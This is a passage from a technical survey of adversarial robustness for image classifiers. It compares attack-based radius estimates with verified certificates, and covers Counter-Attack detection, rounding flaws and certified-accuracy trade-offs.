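The second term is a penalty that falls to zero once another label's score reaches that of the original label. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is left unchanged, even with the penalty. If c is very large, the penalty dominates the gradient until the label changes, and the size of the perturbation has little influence on the path the optimisation takes. Nobody knows the right c for an image in advance, so the attack repeats the whole optimisation for several values.

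This takes a lot of computation. The team tried 12 values of c per image, with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each, and needed an average of 50,609 evaluations per CIFAR-10 image. This reduced the mean distance to 0.289. DeepFool or a third attack, DDN, found shorter distances for a few images, so the team used the shortest of the three distances as its "ground truth". Because this is still a distance found by an attack, the true radii may be smaller.

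### A fixed-size attack inside a binary search

In symbols, the PGD update is

$$x_{\text{new}} = P\big(x_{\text{old}} + t\,\nabla \ell(x_{\text{old}})\big),$$

where ℓ is the loss, t the step size, and P the projection back into the ball and the valid pixel range. A binary search turns this into an estimate of the radius. If the attack succeeds at some size, the search tries a smaller one, and if it fails, a larger one. Ten sizes with 100 steps each cost 1,000 gradient steps, and every restart of the attack adds to that.

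The binary search treats each failed attack as proof that no adversarial example exists within that radius, so a single miss makes the final estimate too high. Suppose the true radius is 0.010 and the search starts between 0 and 0.032. The attack correctly succeeds at 0.016 and correctly fails at 0.008. At 0.012 an adversarial example exists, but the attack misses it. The search then continues only between 0.012 and 0.016, so its answer will be at least 20% too high however long it runs.

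Such misses are common enough to matter. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), tested APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on adversarially trained networks at 8/255. On one CIFAR-10 network, 70.28% of the test images withstood 100 steps of APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 67.29% withstood a version that targeted each wrong label in turn. The first attack therefore missed an adversarial example for at least 2.99% of the images. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the figure was 6%. The targeted attack took about seven times as long (1,938 seconds against 272).

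Much of the difference comes from the loss. Al-Najjar and Jelasity use cross-entropy only to initialise the attack, then switch to a loss that divides the true label's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves this loss unchanged but can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. With a short stabilising phase, their attack reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 67.44% in 275 seconds. A binary search built on this attack would make fewer of these mistakes with the same amount of computation.

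### Attacks that adjust their own radius

Running PGD from scratch at every size wastes what the earlier runs found. Minimum-norm attacks change the radius during a single run instead. Pintor (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which handles ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, the number of changed coordinates. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it as two alternating steps. The δ-step moves the perturbation towards another label within the current ball, and the ε-step resizes the ball. A simple rule for the second step is

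$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma_t)\,\|\delta^{*}\| & \text{if the current point is adversarial,}\\ (1+\gamma_t)\,\varepsilon_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where δ* is the smallest adversarial perturbation so far and γ_t shrinks towards zero. If the best distance is 0.50 and γ_t is 0.1, the ball shrinks to 0.45. If the next point is not adversarial, the ball grows again, to just under 0.50. As γ_t falls, the radius settles near the part of the boundary that the attack has reached.

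Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack in *Adversarial Frontiers*. The attack takes its first radius from a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. It scales the step size with the radius, and at checkpoints it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example so far. A run has 500 steps, or 1,000 queries, since each step needs a forward and a backward pass.

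A minimum-norm attack can still settle on a part of the boundary that isn't the nearest. In the parabola example, the gradient at every point of the x₁-axis lies along that axis. An attack that starts at the origin therefore never leaves the axis and returns a distance of 1, no matter how many steps it takes. If it starts at (0, 0.01) instead, the gradient moves it away from the axis, and it can reach the nearer part of the boundary. This is why attacks restart from random points.

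Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks and kept the shortest distance any of them found for each image. They used 17 networks to choose the number of queries for each attack and tested the result on 13 others. Random restarts used 8,700 of the 12,000 queries in their largest ℓ∞ combination.

They scored each attack by comparing the area under its curve of robust accuracy against ε with the area obtained from all their attacks together. The 12,000-query combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in ℓ1, on 12 in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ scores differed by less than one percentage point on every network, and part of that difference may come from the method, because AutoAttack tests one perturbation size at a time and the team had to interpolate linearly between its results at ten sizes. The minimum-norm attacks had a clearer advantage in the number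 of queries they needed. In ℓ2, they gave a distance for every image with as few as 4,000 queries, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 to test a single size.

The score comes from *AttackBench* (2024), which compares attacks at equal query budgets because researchers had often tested their new attacks under different conditions from older ones. It also found implementation problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or from running at all. A perfect score would mean that an attack matches the best combination of the attacks compared, but all of them could still be far from the true radius.

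### Root-finding along one direction

None of these attacks comes with a limit on its error. Brau and colleagues obtained one for ℓ2 by simplifying the search. They compute the gradient once, at x, and follow that direction to the boundary. For a rival label with lead g,

$$t(x)=\min\{t>0:\ g(x+t\nu)=0\},\qquad \nu=-\frac{\nabla g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2}.$$

This leaves a problem in one variable, which bisection can solve. The line may cross the boundary more than once, so the method first halves the far end of the interval several times and keeps the closest of these points that has the other label. It then bisects from there, and repeats all this for each rival. This takes one gradient and about 17 evaluations per label.

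The distances are worse than DeepFool's, with a mean of 0.483 on the CIFAR-10 network against 0.346. In return, there is a theorem. For any ρ between √2 and 2 there is a distance σ such that every input within σ of the boundary satisfies

$$\frac{t(x)}{\rho}\ \le\ R(x)\ \le\ t(x).$$

Close to a smooth boundary, the boundary looks almost flat, and the gradient at x points almost directly at its nearest point. The proof needs three conditions:

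- The lead g is smooth.
- Its gradient is not zero anywhere on the boundary.
- The boundary does not extend to infinity.

The guaranteed σ is larger when the gradient is steep and smaller when g curves sharply. For a linear classifier, σ has no limit. On the parabola, the line from the origin gives t/R = 1/0.484 ≈ 2.07. No allowed ρ covers this ratio, so the origin is too far away. From (0.9, 0), the line reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.1, and no other boundary point is closer.

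The conditions are hard to apply to real networks. A ReLU network isn't smooth because it has kinks, so the team has to assume that some smooth function behaves the same way on practical inputs. No one can compute σ for an arbitrary network either, so the team estimated it from test images and obtained 0.13 on CIFAR-10 for ρ ≈ 1.46. When they checked the estimate with attacks, it failed for a few images on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. Without a known σ, dividing t(x) by ρ estimates the radius but doesn't certify it.

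CLEVER also estimates the radius. Dividing g(x) by the steepest slope of g near x would give a certified radius, but CLEVER only estimates this slope. It samples gradients at random points near x and extrapolates to the steepest slope with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The radius is too large if the estimated slope is too low and too small if it is too high, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

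Brau and colleagues tested CLEVER with 20 gradient samples per label. Its supposed lower bound was larger than a known attack distance for 32% of the MNIST images and 67% of the traffic signs. The recommended number of samples is 512,000, so the test is only weak evidence about CLEVER's accuracy in normal use.

### Bracketing the radius with a complete verifier

A complete verifier checks one radius at a time, and either proves that the label stays the same throughout the ball or returns a counterexample. For ReLU networks, it can split the problem into cases according to whether each neuron passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every neuron's state is known, the network is linear.

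Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a lower bound on the label's lead that holds across the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise, they pick a neuron that could be in either state, treat the two states as separate cases, and compute tighter bounds for each.

Binary search uses these answers to narrow down the interval that contains the radius. A proof at one radius also holds at all smaller radii, and a counterexample at one radius is also valid at all larger ones. The k-binary search that Bosman and colleagues used for their robustness distributions tests k radii in parallel and cancels any query that another answer has made unnecessary. The table shows a search with k = 2 on their grid from 0.001 to 0.399, for an invented image with a true radius of 0.060.

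| Round | Radii tested | Answers | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.133 and 0.267 | Counterexample at 0.133, other query cancelled | 0 to 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.043 and 0.089 | Proof at 0.043, counterexample at 0.089 | 0.043 to 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.059 and 0.073 | Proof at 0.059, counterexample at 0.073 | 0.059 to 0.073 |
| 4 | 0.063 and 0.069 | Counterexample at 0.063, other query cancelled | 0.059 to 0.063 |
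| 5 | 0.061 | Counterexample | 0.059 to 0.061 |

The certified radius is 0.059. If the last query had timed out, it would still be 0.059, but the bracket would extend to 0.063. A timeout at 0.059 would have lowered the certified radius, which would then come from a proof at a smaller radius.

In theory, ordinary binary search needs at most 8 queries on this grid, and the version with k = 2 needs at most 11 if no more than one answer is missing. They actually averaged 12.7 and 11.8 queries, because the verifier often returned no result. Across all values of k tested, about 9% of 107,495 queries ran out of memory or exceeded the one-hour limit.

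Running more queries in parallel shortens the wait but uses more total computation. With k = 8, the average wait per image was less than half that of ordinary binary search, but processor time rose from 2.8 to 7.6 hours. With k = 16, the wait was longer than with k = 8 because each query had less memory.

### Why exact search is hard, and what it can handle

A complete verifier's task is NP-hard because a complete verifier can solve 3-SAT puzzles. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that encodes such puzzles as ReLU networks with one hidden layer. A simplified version works as follows.

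Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or not b or c" fails only for a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, so the penalty max(0, b − a − c) is 1 for that choice and 0 for every other choice of zeros and ones. Variables can also take values between 0 and 1, so each has a second penalty, max(0, a) − max(0, 2a − 1) for a, which is positive for those values and zero at 0 and 1. The network adds the penalties for all clauses and variables and outputs "solved" if the total is zero and "unsolved" otherwise.

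The inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point (½, …, ½), which has the label "unsolved". Every input in the ball has this label exactly when the puzzle has no solution. An algorithm that answered every verification question efficiently would therefore also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP efficiently. Maleki and Adibi (2026) point out in *Cascading Robustness Verification* that the worst-case computation for the complete verifiers in use grows exponentially with network size.

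A worst case is a poor guide to a typical photograph, and verifiers now handle much larger networks than those in the MNIST experiments. The 2025 competition included residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and allowed 100 seconds to check each image at one radius. The organisers also list VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks change only a single pixel. The two vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters because their designers had to shrink them to make verification feasible. By comparison, the WideResNet-28-10 that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked has about 36 million parameters.

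These are the sizes of the networks in the benchmarks, and the tools did not necessarily solve every task. The number of parameters is also only a rough guide to difficulty. One benchmark in the competition rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that could be in either state, which makes verification harder without changing any radius.

Incomplete verifiers avoid some of this computation by replacing the network with a simpler approximation that includes all its possible outputs. They can fail to certify a radius at which the network is robust, so a binary search that uses them gives only a lower bound on the true radius.

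Maleki and Adibi show that combining a fast verifier with a slow one helps. On an MNIST network, attacks showed that at most 48% of the inputs could be robust. A slow verifier based on semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation, certified 22% in 156 minutes. They certified 36% in 72 minutes by running a fast linear verifier first and using the slow one only on the remaining inputs. The slow verifier should have been more precise, but it often failed to converge. Another 12% of the inputs were neither successfully attacked nor certified, so their robustness is unknown.

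### When rounding breaks the proof

Jin and colleagues built an attack that uses rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside a supposedly certified ball. It moves the input toward the closest part of the decision boundary, stopping just within the computed certified radius. It then tries many neighbouring floating-point numbers until rounding changes the label. Ordinary attacks such as PGD don't search finely enough to find these points.

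The attack succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers and on up to 15% for an MNIST neural network certified with a leading verifier, although in theory it should never succeed. These rates count a perturbation as small enough if its length, also computed with rounding, is within the certified radius. When Jin and colleagues required the true length to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

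Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the error depends on the model and the data. In some cases the attack still worked after the radius was reduced by 0.1. The proposed remedy is interval arithmetic, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and always rounds outwards. The certified radius comes from the lower limit, which cannot exceed the true value.

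Rounding also affects counterexamples. The organisers of the 2025 competition found some that changed the label on one machine but not on another. They scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 0 to 19 for one verifier and from 2 to 20 for another. An error this small rarely matters when the radii on the grid are 0.002 apart, but it does if an attacker can choose inputs right at the edge of the certified ball.

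### Methods, bounds and costs

Costs are for one input, with the settings described above.

| Method | What it gives | Cost | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | Upper bound | About 3 steps, with a gradient for each label | Any network with usable gradients |
| Carlini–Wagner penalty | Upper bound | Tens of thousands of gradient steps | Same, but slow for many images |
| PGD in a binary search | Upper bound | About 1,000 gradient steps per start | Any network with usable gradients |
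| Minimum-norm attacks | Upper bound | 500 gradient steps per run, 2,000 to 6,000 for a combination | ImageNet models |
| Root-finding along the gradient | Upper bound, and a lower bound after division by ρ if σ is known | One gradient and about 17 evaluations per label | Tested on CIFAR-10 networks |
| CLEVER | Estimate, neither an upper nor a lower bound | 512,000 gradients recommended | Any network with usable gradients |
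| Incomplete verifier in a binary search | Lower bound | One relaxed problem per rival label and radius | Larger networks with linear bounds, small ones with semidefinite programming |
| Complete verifier in a binary search | Lower and upper bound | About 12 queries of up to an hour each | Full brackets for small MNIST networks, single radii for networks with a few million parameters |

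## Can the distance found by an attack stand in for a proof?

Complete verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than those people use, so a per-input search usually has to rely on attacks, which give only upper bounds on the radius. Attack distances could still stand in for a proof if they exceed the true radii by a small, predictable amount that an opponent can't increase.

A search for each input must improve on the fixed-radius assumption, which can fail even on training images. *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier* (2024) shows several training images for which tiny perturbations change the label predicted by a network with state-of-the-art adversarial training.

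### Ten inputs under different rules

In an invented example, ten inputs have true radii of 2, 5, 7, 9, 10, 12, 14, 18, 22 and 30, and ε is 8. The unit could be 1/255. A perfect rule would accept the seven inputs that are stable at 8 and reject the other three.

If we trust ε everywhere, we accept all ten inputs, including those with radii 2, 5 and 7. Suppose instead that we use an attack that always returns a distance 20% larger than the true radius. For the input with radius 7 it returns 8.4, which wrongly passes a threshold of 8. Raising the threshold to 10 removes this mistake and still accepts the input with radius 9, whose attack distance is 10.8. Now suppose a conservative verifier can prove 60% of each radius. For the input with radius 12 it proves only 7.2, which is below the original threshold of 8, so it accepts no input with a radius below 14.

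| Rule | Inputs accepted | False approvals | Stable inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust ε everywhere | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Attack distance above 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Attack distance above 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Proved radius above 8 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

The attack with the higher threshold does better than the proof here, but only because its error is the same on every input. If the attack overestimated the radius of 7 by 50%, it would return 10.5, and that input would pass the threshold of 10. The rule's safety therefore depends on the largest overestimates among inputs whose radii are below ε, so a low average error is not enough.

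Marro and Lombardi note that an attack and a conservative verifier can also be used together. In the example, the attack finds counterexamples within 8 for the inputs with radii 2 and 5, and the verifier accepts the four most stable inputs. Only the inputs with radii 7, 9, 10 and 12 would still need a complete verifier.

### Why a clean input needs a radius of 2ε

The system receives an input x′. If there is an attacker, x′ may differ from the clean input x by up to ε, and the system has no access to x. Measuring the radius at x′ still gives some information about x.

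If R(x′) > ε, the clean input has the same label as x′ because it lies within ε of x′, so any perturbation has failed to change the prediction. An exact check therefore flags every x′ whose label the attacker changed.

A clean input with R(x) > 2ε passes the check whatever the attacker does. The attacker can't change its label, because the perturbation is smaller than R(x), and by the triangle inequality

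$$R(x')\ \ge\ R(x)-\|x'-x\|\ \ge\ R(x)-\varepsilon\ >\ \varepsilon.$$

If the clean radius R(x) is between ε and 2ε, an attacker can still make the check flag the input. Moving x by ε straight towards the nearest differently labelled point keeps its label the same but reduces the distance to that point to R(x) − ε, which is less than ε.

If the ten radii above belong to clean inputs and an attacker may change each input by up to 8, a system that trusts ε everywhere returns the clean label for seven inputs, and the attacker can change the labels of the other three. An exact check never returns a changed label, but the attacker can make it flag every input except those with radii 18, 22 and 30. The system then withholds four labels that the attacker could not have changed. The exact check is worth using if a wrong answer does much more harm than a delay, but not if the system has to answer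 every time.

The loss can be large on real networks. In experiments by Sridhar and colleagues, the network trained at 8/255 classified 68.50% of the test images correctly under attacks of 4/255, and 48.77% under attacks of 8/255. With an exact check at ε = 4/255, up to 68.50% of the images could therefore get a correct, unflagged answer without an attack, but at most 48.77% could be guaranteed one under attack.

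An inexact attack needs a larger margin. If the distance it finds never exceeds the true radius by more than a fraction k, a threshold of (1 + k)ε rules out false approvals, and every clean input with a radius above (2 + k)ε passes. With k = 0.2 and ε = 8, the threshold is 9.6, and every clean input with a radius above 17.6 passes.

All of this relies on distance being symmetric, meaning x is as far from x′ as x′ is from x. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give an example where symmetry fails. If an attacker can only insert words into a text, the check must look for the clean text among versions of the input with words deleted.

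### Counter-Attack and the hardness of fooling it

Counter-Attack applies this check to each input. Marro and Lombardi prove that the guarantee holds for any classifier if the attack is exact. They present the method as a complement to adversarial training, because it would flag nearly every input to a model with small radii.

A guarantee in ℓ2 at radius ε also covers ℓ∞ attacks of size up to ε/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ2 radius of ε = 0.5, this is 0.5/√3072 ≈ 0.009, or about 2.3/255, which is less than a third of the usual ℓ∞ size.

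An attacker with a larger budget can get past even an exact check, but the check adds at least ε to the distance the attacker needs. Suppose x′ has a different label from x and passes the check. Every point closer to x than R(x) has the label of x, and because x′ passes, every point within ε of x′ has the label of x′. These two balls can't overlap, so x′ must be at least R(x) + ε away from x.

Marro and Lombardi also compare the computational difficulty of attack and defence. Finding an adversarial example means finding one perturbation that changes the label. This problem is in NP because a proposed perturbation is easy to check by running the network on it. Training a robust network means finding parameters for which *every* allowed perturbation leaves the label unchanged. Checking proposed parameters requires solving a verification problem, which is itself hard.

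"Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification" proves that finding parameters that make a network robust is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if the network only has to be robust at one input. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an NP-style search could solve if it could also get instant answers to any question in NP. Complexity theorists generally expect this class to be strictly larger than NP, but that is unproven. If they are right, a defender who relies on training alone has a harder problem than the attacker, whose problem is in NP.

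Counter-Attack makes the attacker's problem harder than the defender's. The defender only has to solve the attack problem at one input, which is NP-hard. An attacker with a budget above ε has to find a misclassified point where every point within ε gets the same wrong label. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which puts it one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy. Their results also imply that no other defence can create a larger gap, because fooling a classifier is never more than one level harder than running it.

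These worst-case results give little assurance about any particular network. For the linear classifier with boundary 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 5, the point (1, 1) has an ℓ2 radius of 0.4. If the check uses ε = 0.5, a step of slightly more than 0.9 straight across the boundary fools it, and an attacker can find that step without any search. Marro and Lombardi expect Counter-Attack to be easy to fool in practice when the attacker's budget is much larger than ε. The theorems also assume an exact attack, which is infeasible for large networks.

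### How closely attack distances follow exact ones

Any practical version of the check has to use heuristic attacks, so Marro and Lombardi measured how far the distances found by such attacks are from the exact ones. They took about 2,300 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained nine small networks, using three architectures and three kinds of training: ordinary, adversarial with PGD, and adversarial with a pruning method that makes verification easier.

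For UG100, a public dataset of adversarial examples, researchers ran seven searches on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. Six were attacks: PGD, the closely related BIM, the single-step Fast Gradient attack, DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner and Brendel–Bethge, which moves along the decision boundary. The seventh added uniform noise. MIPVerify, a complete verifier, then computed the exact ℓ∞ distances. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours.

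The table gives averages over the nine networks for each dataset. R² is the share of the variation in one distance explained by a straight-line fit to the other.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of mean attack distance over mean exact distance, thorough settings | 4.09% | 2.21% |
| The same, faster settings | 4.65% | 2.04% |
| Images with an error below 1/255, thorough settings | 79.8% | 98.4% |
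| R², thorough settings | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| R², faster settings | 0.990 | 0.998 |

Marro and Lombardi care more about whether an attack's error is predictable than about how large it is. An attack that always returned distances 10% too large would be as good as an exact one, because dividing by 1.1 would correct them. They therefore propose taking images whose exact distances are known, fitting a line that predicts those distances from the attack's, and using it to correct the attack's distances on new images.

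Even an R² as high as 0.992 allows false approvals, because it leaves a typical error of √0.008 ≈ 9% of the standard deviation of the distances. If the standard deviation were 0.02, for example, the typical error after correction would be about 0.0018, enough to misjudge images whose radii are just below ε. A fitted line also passes through the middle of the data, so roughly half of the corrected distances would still be too large.

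A safer correction would put nearly all the estimates below the true radius. Marro and Lombardi also tried quantile fitting, which can do this, and say it may be more reliable. Choosing the margin to give a known error rate on new inputs is a separate statistical problem.

The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. With the thorough settings, a pool of only BIM, Brendel–Bethge and Carlini–Wagner reached an R² of 0.988 on MNIST and 0.935 on CIFAR-10. The same pool reached 0.993 on CIFAR-10 with the faster settings, so extra computation doesn't necessarily make the distances more predictable. Removing the Fast Gradient attack and the uniform noise from the full pool changed the mean R² by much less than 0.001.

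### What the small networks leave unproved

The networks had between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, because computing exact distances for larger ones requires too much computation. The WideResNet-28-10 that Al-Najjar and Jelasity attacked has about 450 times as many parameters as the largest of these networks. The CIFAR-10 networks were also inaccurate. They classified 48% to 56% of the test images correctly with ordinary training, 45% to 51% with PGD training, and only 32% to 37% with the pruning method. An overestimate of 2% on such networks may not carry over to a model with 94% accuracy, whose decision boundary could be much more complicated.

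Marro and Lombardi's figures also exclude the images for which MIPVerify didn't find the optimum, on average 12% of the MNIST examples and 16% of the CIFAR-10 examples. If attacks also do badly on the inputs that are hard for the verifier, the true errors are larger than the reported ones.

For full-sized networks, the best available test is to compare attacks with each other. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) used FAB to estimate the radius of every test image on a range of robust models, most of them from RobustBench. To check these estimates, it compared the share of images that were classified correctly and had a FAB distance above 8/255 with the robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. The mean absolute difference was 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

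The agreement with AutoAttack is encouraging for FAB, a single attack that also gives a distance for each image. But AutoAttack includes FAB, so the two results aren't independent, and both attacks can miss the same adversarial examples.

### An earlier check based on proved radii

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, had already proposed checking the radius of each input as it arrives, but with a verifier instead of an attack. They also had a different goal, which was to detect wrong answers whether or not an attacker had caused them. They thought the radius could help because they had noticed that correctly classified inputs tend to have much larger radii than misclassified ones.

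They ran a binary search with the verifier ERAN on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons. Each query took 11 seconds on average in ERAN's complete mode and under a second in an incomplete mode. The incomplete mode proved radii between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, except for those that came out as zero. Because of that variation, it rejects some stable inputs, as in the ten-input example.

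On a larger convolutional network for MNIST, they tested a threshold of 0.01 on the first 100 images in each of several groups. The check rejected:

- 3% of the correctly classified images
- 75% of the misclassified unperturbed images
- 95% of the adversarial images from the Fast Gradient attack at size 0.1
- all of the adversarial images from the same attack at size 0.05, from Carlini–Wagner and from HopSkipJump, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients

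On a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy, the radii of correctly classified images were almost indistinguishable from those of Fast Gradient examples. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's low accuracy. They couldn't test the better CIFAR-10 networks of the time because the verifiers didn't support some of their layer types.

Attack distances can also help detect mistakes. *RAT* (2025) used an estimated radius as a confidence score on CIFAR-10 and measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC was 0.926 for a network with ordinary training and 0.955 for one with adversarial training. Assigning the same radius ε to every input would give 0.5, which is chance level. The estimated radii therefore help distinguish correct predictions from wrong ones, which the training radius can't do,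 but this doesn't show that any particular radius is accurate.

### Few direct comparisons

Direct comparisons of the two rules are scarce. A good one would take a single adversarially trained model, treat the training radius as known at every input, and compare it with the radii an attack finds on the same inputs. It would also repeat the test on shifted data. Each of the studies above covers only part of this.

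The most closely related paper is *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which compares a fixed amount of smoothing noise with an amount that a second network selects for each image. Selecting the noise for each image helps, but less so when the attacker also targets the selecting network. This comparison doesn't test the fixed-radius assumption, because a noise level is not a robustness radius.

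Anyone who runs the missing comparison will need to reserve the word "certified" for radii that have been proved. If the training radius counted as proved at every input, the "certified accuracy" at ε would equal the ordinary accuracy. For the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, that would be 93.68%, although known attacks show that at most 73.71% of the test images are both correct and stable. On shifted data, it would again equal the ordinary accuracy, so it couldn't show any loss of stability. If attack distances counted as certified radii, the "certified accuracy" would be the empirical robust accuracy, which is closer to the truth but also unproved.

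The published leaderboard figures allow a rough comparison on unperturbed test images. For the best CIFAR-10 model, trusting ε = 8/255 wrongly approves at least 20% of them. Checking each image with AutoAttack would catch most of these mistakes. On MeanSparse, another leading CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack would still wrongly accept about 2% of the images, which other attacks apparently broke, plus any that nobody has broken yet. A search therefore removes perhaps nine tenths of the known mistakes. It would be wrong to expect the same reduction on images that an attacker has chosen.

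### Attackers who know about the check

The measured errors of a few per cent come from ordinary test images. In a deployed system, an attacker chooses x′ and can look for points where the defender's search works badly, so the average error may not hold there. For the two-dimensional classifier with a parabolic boundary, a gradient attack that starts at the origin returns a distance of 1, although the true radius is 0.484. A check at ε = 0.5 based on this attack would accept the origin with a wide margin when it should reject it.

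Using new random starts for every query makes it harder for an attacker to plan around a specific run, but a large network may have regions where nearly every start fails. The Σ₂ᵖ theorem doesn't protect against this, because the attacker now needs only a wrongly labelled point from which the search fails, rather than one whose entire neighbourhood has the wrong label.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) tests a check of this kind. The check runs a fixed number of PGD steps from each input and rejects the input if the label changes. The paper credits the idea to Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) and Tramèr (2022). To evaluate the check, it develops strong adaptive attacks, which take the check into account. Adaptive attacks are the right test for a heuristic check, since Marro and Lombardi list several detectors of adversarial examples that looked effective until someone designed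 an attack against them.

Using attack distance to detect tampering can look almost perfect against attackers who ignore the check. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020) attacks each received input and uses the distance to decide whether it was tampered with. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this approaches perfect separation of clean images from Carlini–Wagner examples as the original attack runs longer. Carlini–Wagner minimizes the perturbation, so its result moves closer to the decision boundary, where a second attack needs only a tiny step to change the label back.

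An attacker can evade a check that flags small robustness radii by moving the input further past the decision boundary. The small MNIST network of Liu and colleagues shows this effect, although nobody was trying to evade the check. Over ten images per group, the mean proved radius was 0.0020 for Carlini–Wagner examples, 0.0091 for Fast Gradient examples of size 0.1, and 0.0227 for correctly classified images. Fast Gradient is the cruder attack and makes larger changes, and its examples were harder to distinguish from clean images by their radii.

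### The cost of each query

An attack search adds computation to every prediction. Marro and Lombardi ran their faster attack settings in about eight hours on one desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. If that time covered all 18 networks, each image took roughly 0.7 seconds per network. These networks were hundreds of times smaller than a WideResNet.

Proofs aren't necessarily slower than attacks. For randomized smoothing on ImageNet, Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the network 2,000 times per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate. A minimum-norm attack with 500 steps needs about 1,000 forward and backward passes, so for some models a certificate that holds with high probability takes about as much compute as a good attack. Zargarbashi and colleagues also point out that most inputs to a deployed system are likely to be clean, so using this much compute on every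 input is wasteful.

Their remedy is a substitute that needs only one run for the check, though its guarantee holds only on average over inputs. *RRISE* (2026) also avoids heavy sampling at query time. It computes radii in advance, with 10,000 noisy samples per image in its main setting, and trains a surrogate model to predict them. Such methods might make searching each input unnecessary, but they have their own errors.

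Handling the flagged inputs can take more resources than computing the check. On the best CIFAR-10 model, an accurate check at 8/255 would flag about 20% of the test images even though they are unattacked and the model labels them correctly. It would also flag any misclassified images close to the boundary. If a person reviewed every flag, a system that handles a million images a day would send about 200,000 of them to reviewers.

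### Whether even a proof gives security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that even sound certificates don't yet make a deployed model secure. A certificate doesn't show that a label is correct, so an adversarial example can also be certified. Certified adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing. This objection applies directly to the check by Liu and colleagues, which relies on such a difference in radii.

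This argument has less force against a check at a known ε. Cullen and colleagues accept that if every attack is smaller than the certified radius, the prediction can't have changed. A benchmark's rules can enforce that limit, but a person who uploads a picture to a website can change it by any amount, or rotate it, which the usual norms don't cover. An exact check still forces an attacker to move the input by at least R(x) + ε, though for small ε this change may still be too small for a person to notice.

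Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, argue that certification is worthwhile because it ends the cycle in which each new defence falls to a stronger attack. They regard robustness to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, not as complete protection. This seems the better way to read a certificate. Its guarantee is narrow but permanent, whereas an approval based on an attack distance can turn out to be wrong when someone publishes a better attack.

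Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by revealing where adversarial examples cannot be. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. Counter-Attack's distances can also be kept secret, but it's harder to hide which inputs it flags. If the system visibly refuses to answer or hands the input to a person, an attacker can submit slightly different versions of an image and learn which pass.

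## What does a proved radius cost in accuracy?

Fewer predictions can be certified as the radius grows. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network with 256 million parameters that labels 85.0% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They can prove that 73.2% of the images keep their correct label under any ℓ2 change of up to 36/255. This share drops to 58.8% at 72/255 and to 43.3% at 108/255. Even 108/255, about 0.42, is smaller than the 0.5 that attacks on CIFAR-10 usually use.

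### Certified accuracy as a curve

Let C(x) be the certified radius at x and y the true label. Certified accuracy is then a function of the radius r:

$$c(r)=\Pr\big[f(x)=y\ \text{ and }\ C(x)\ge r\big].$$

The curve never rises, and the drop between two points is the share of images whose certified radius lies between them, so a few points on the curve are enough for a rough picture of the spread. For the network above:

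| Prediction and certified ℓ2 radius | Share of test images |
|---|---|
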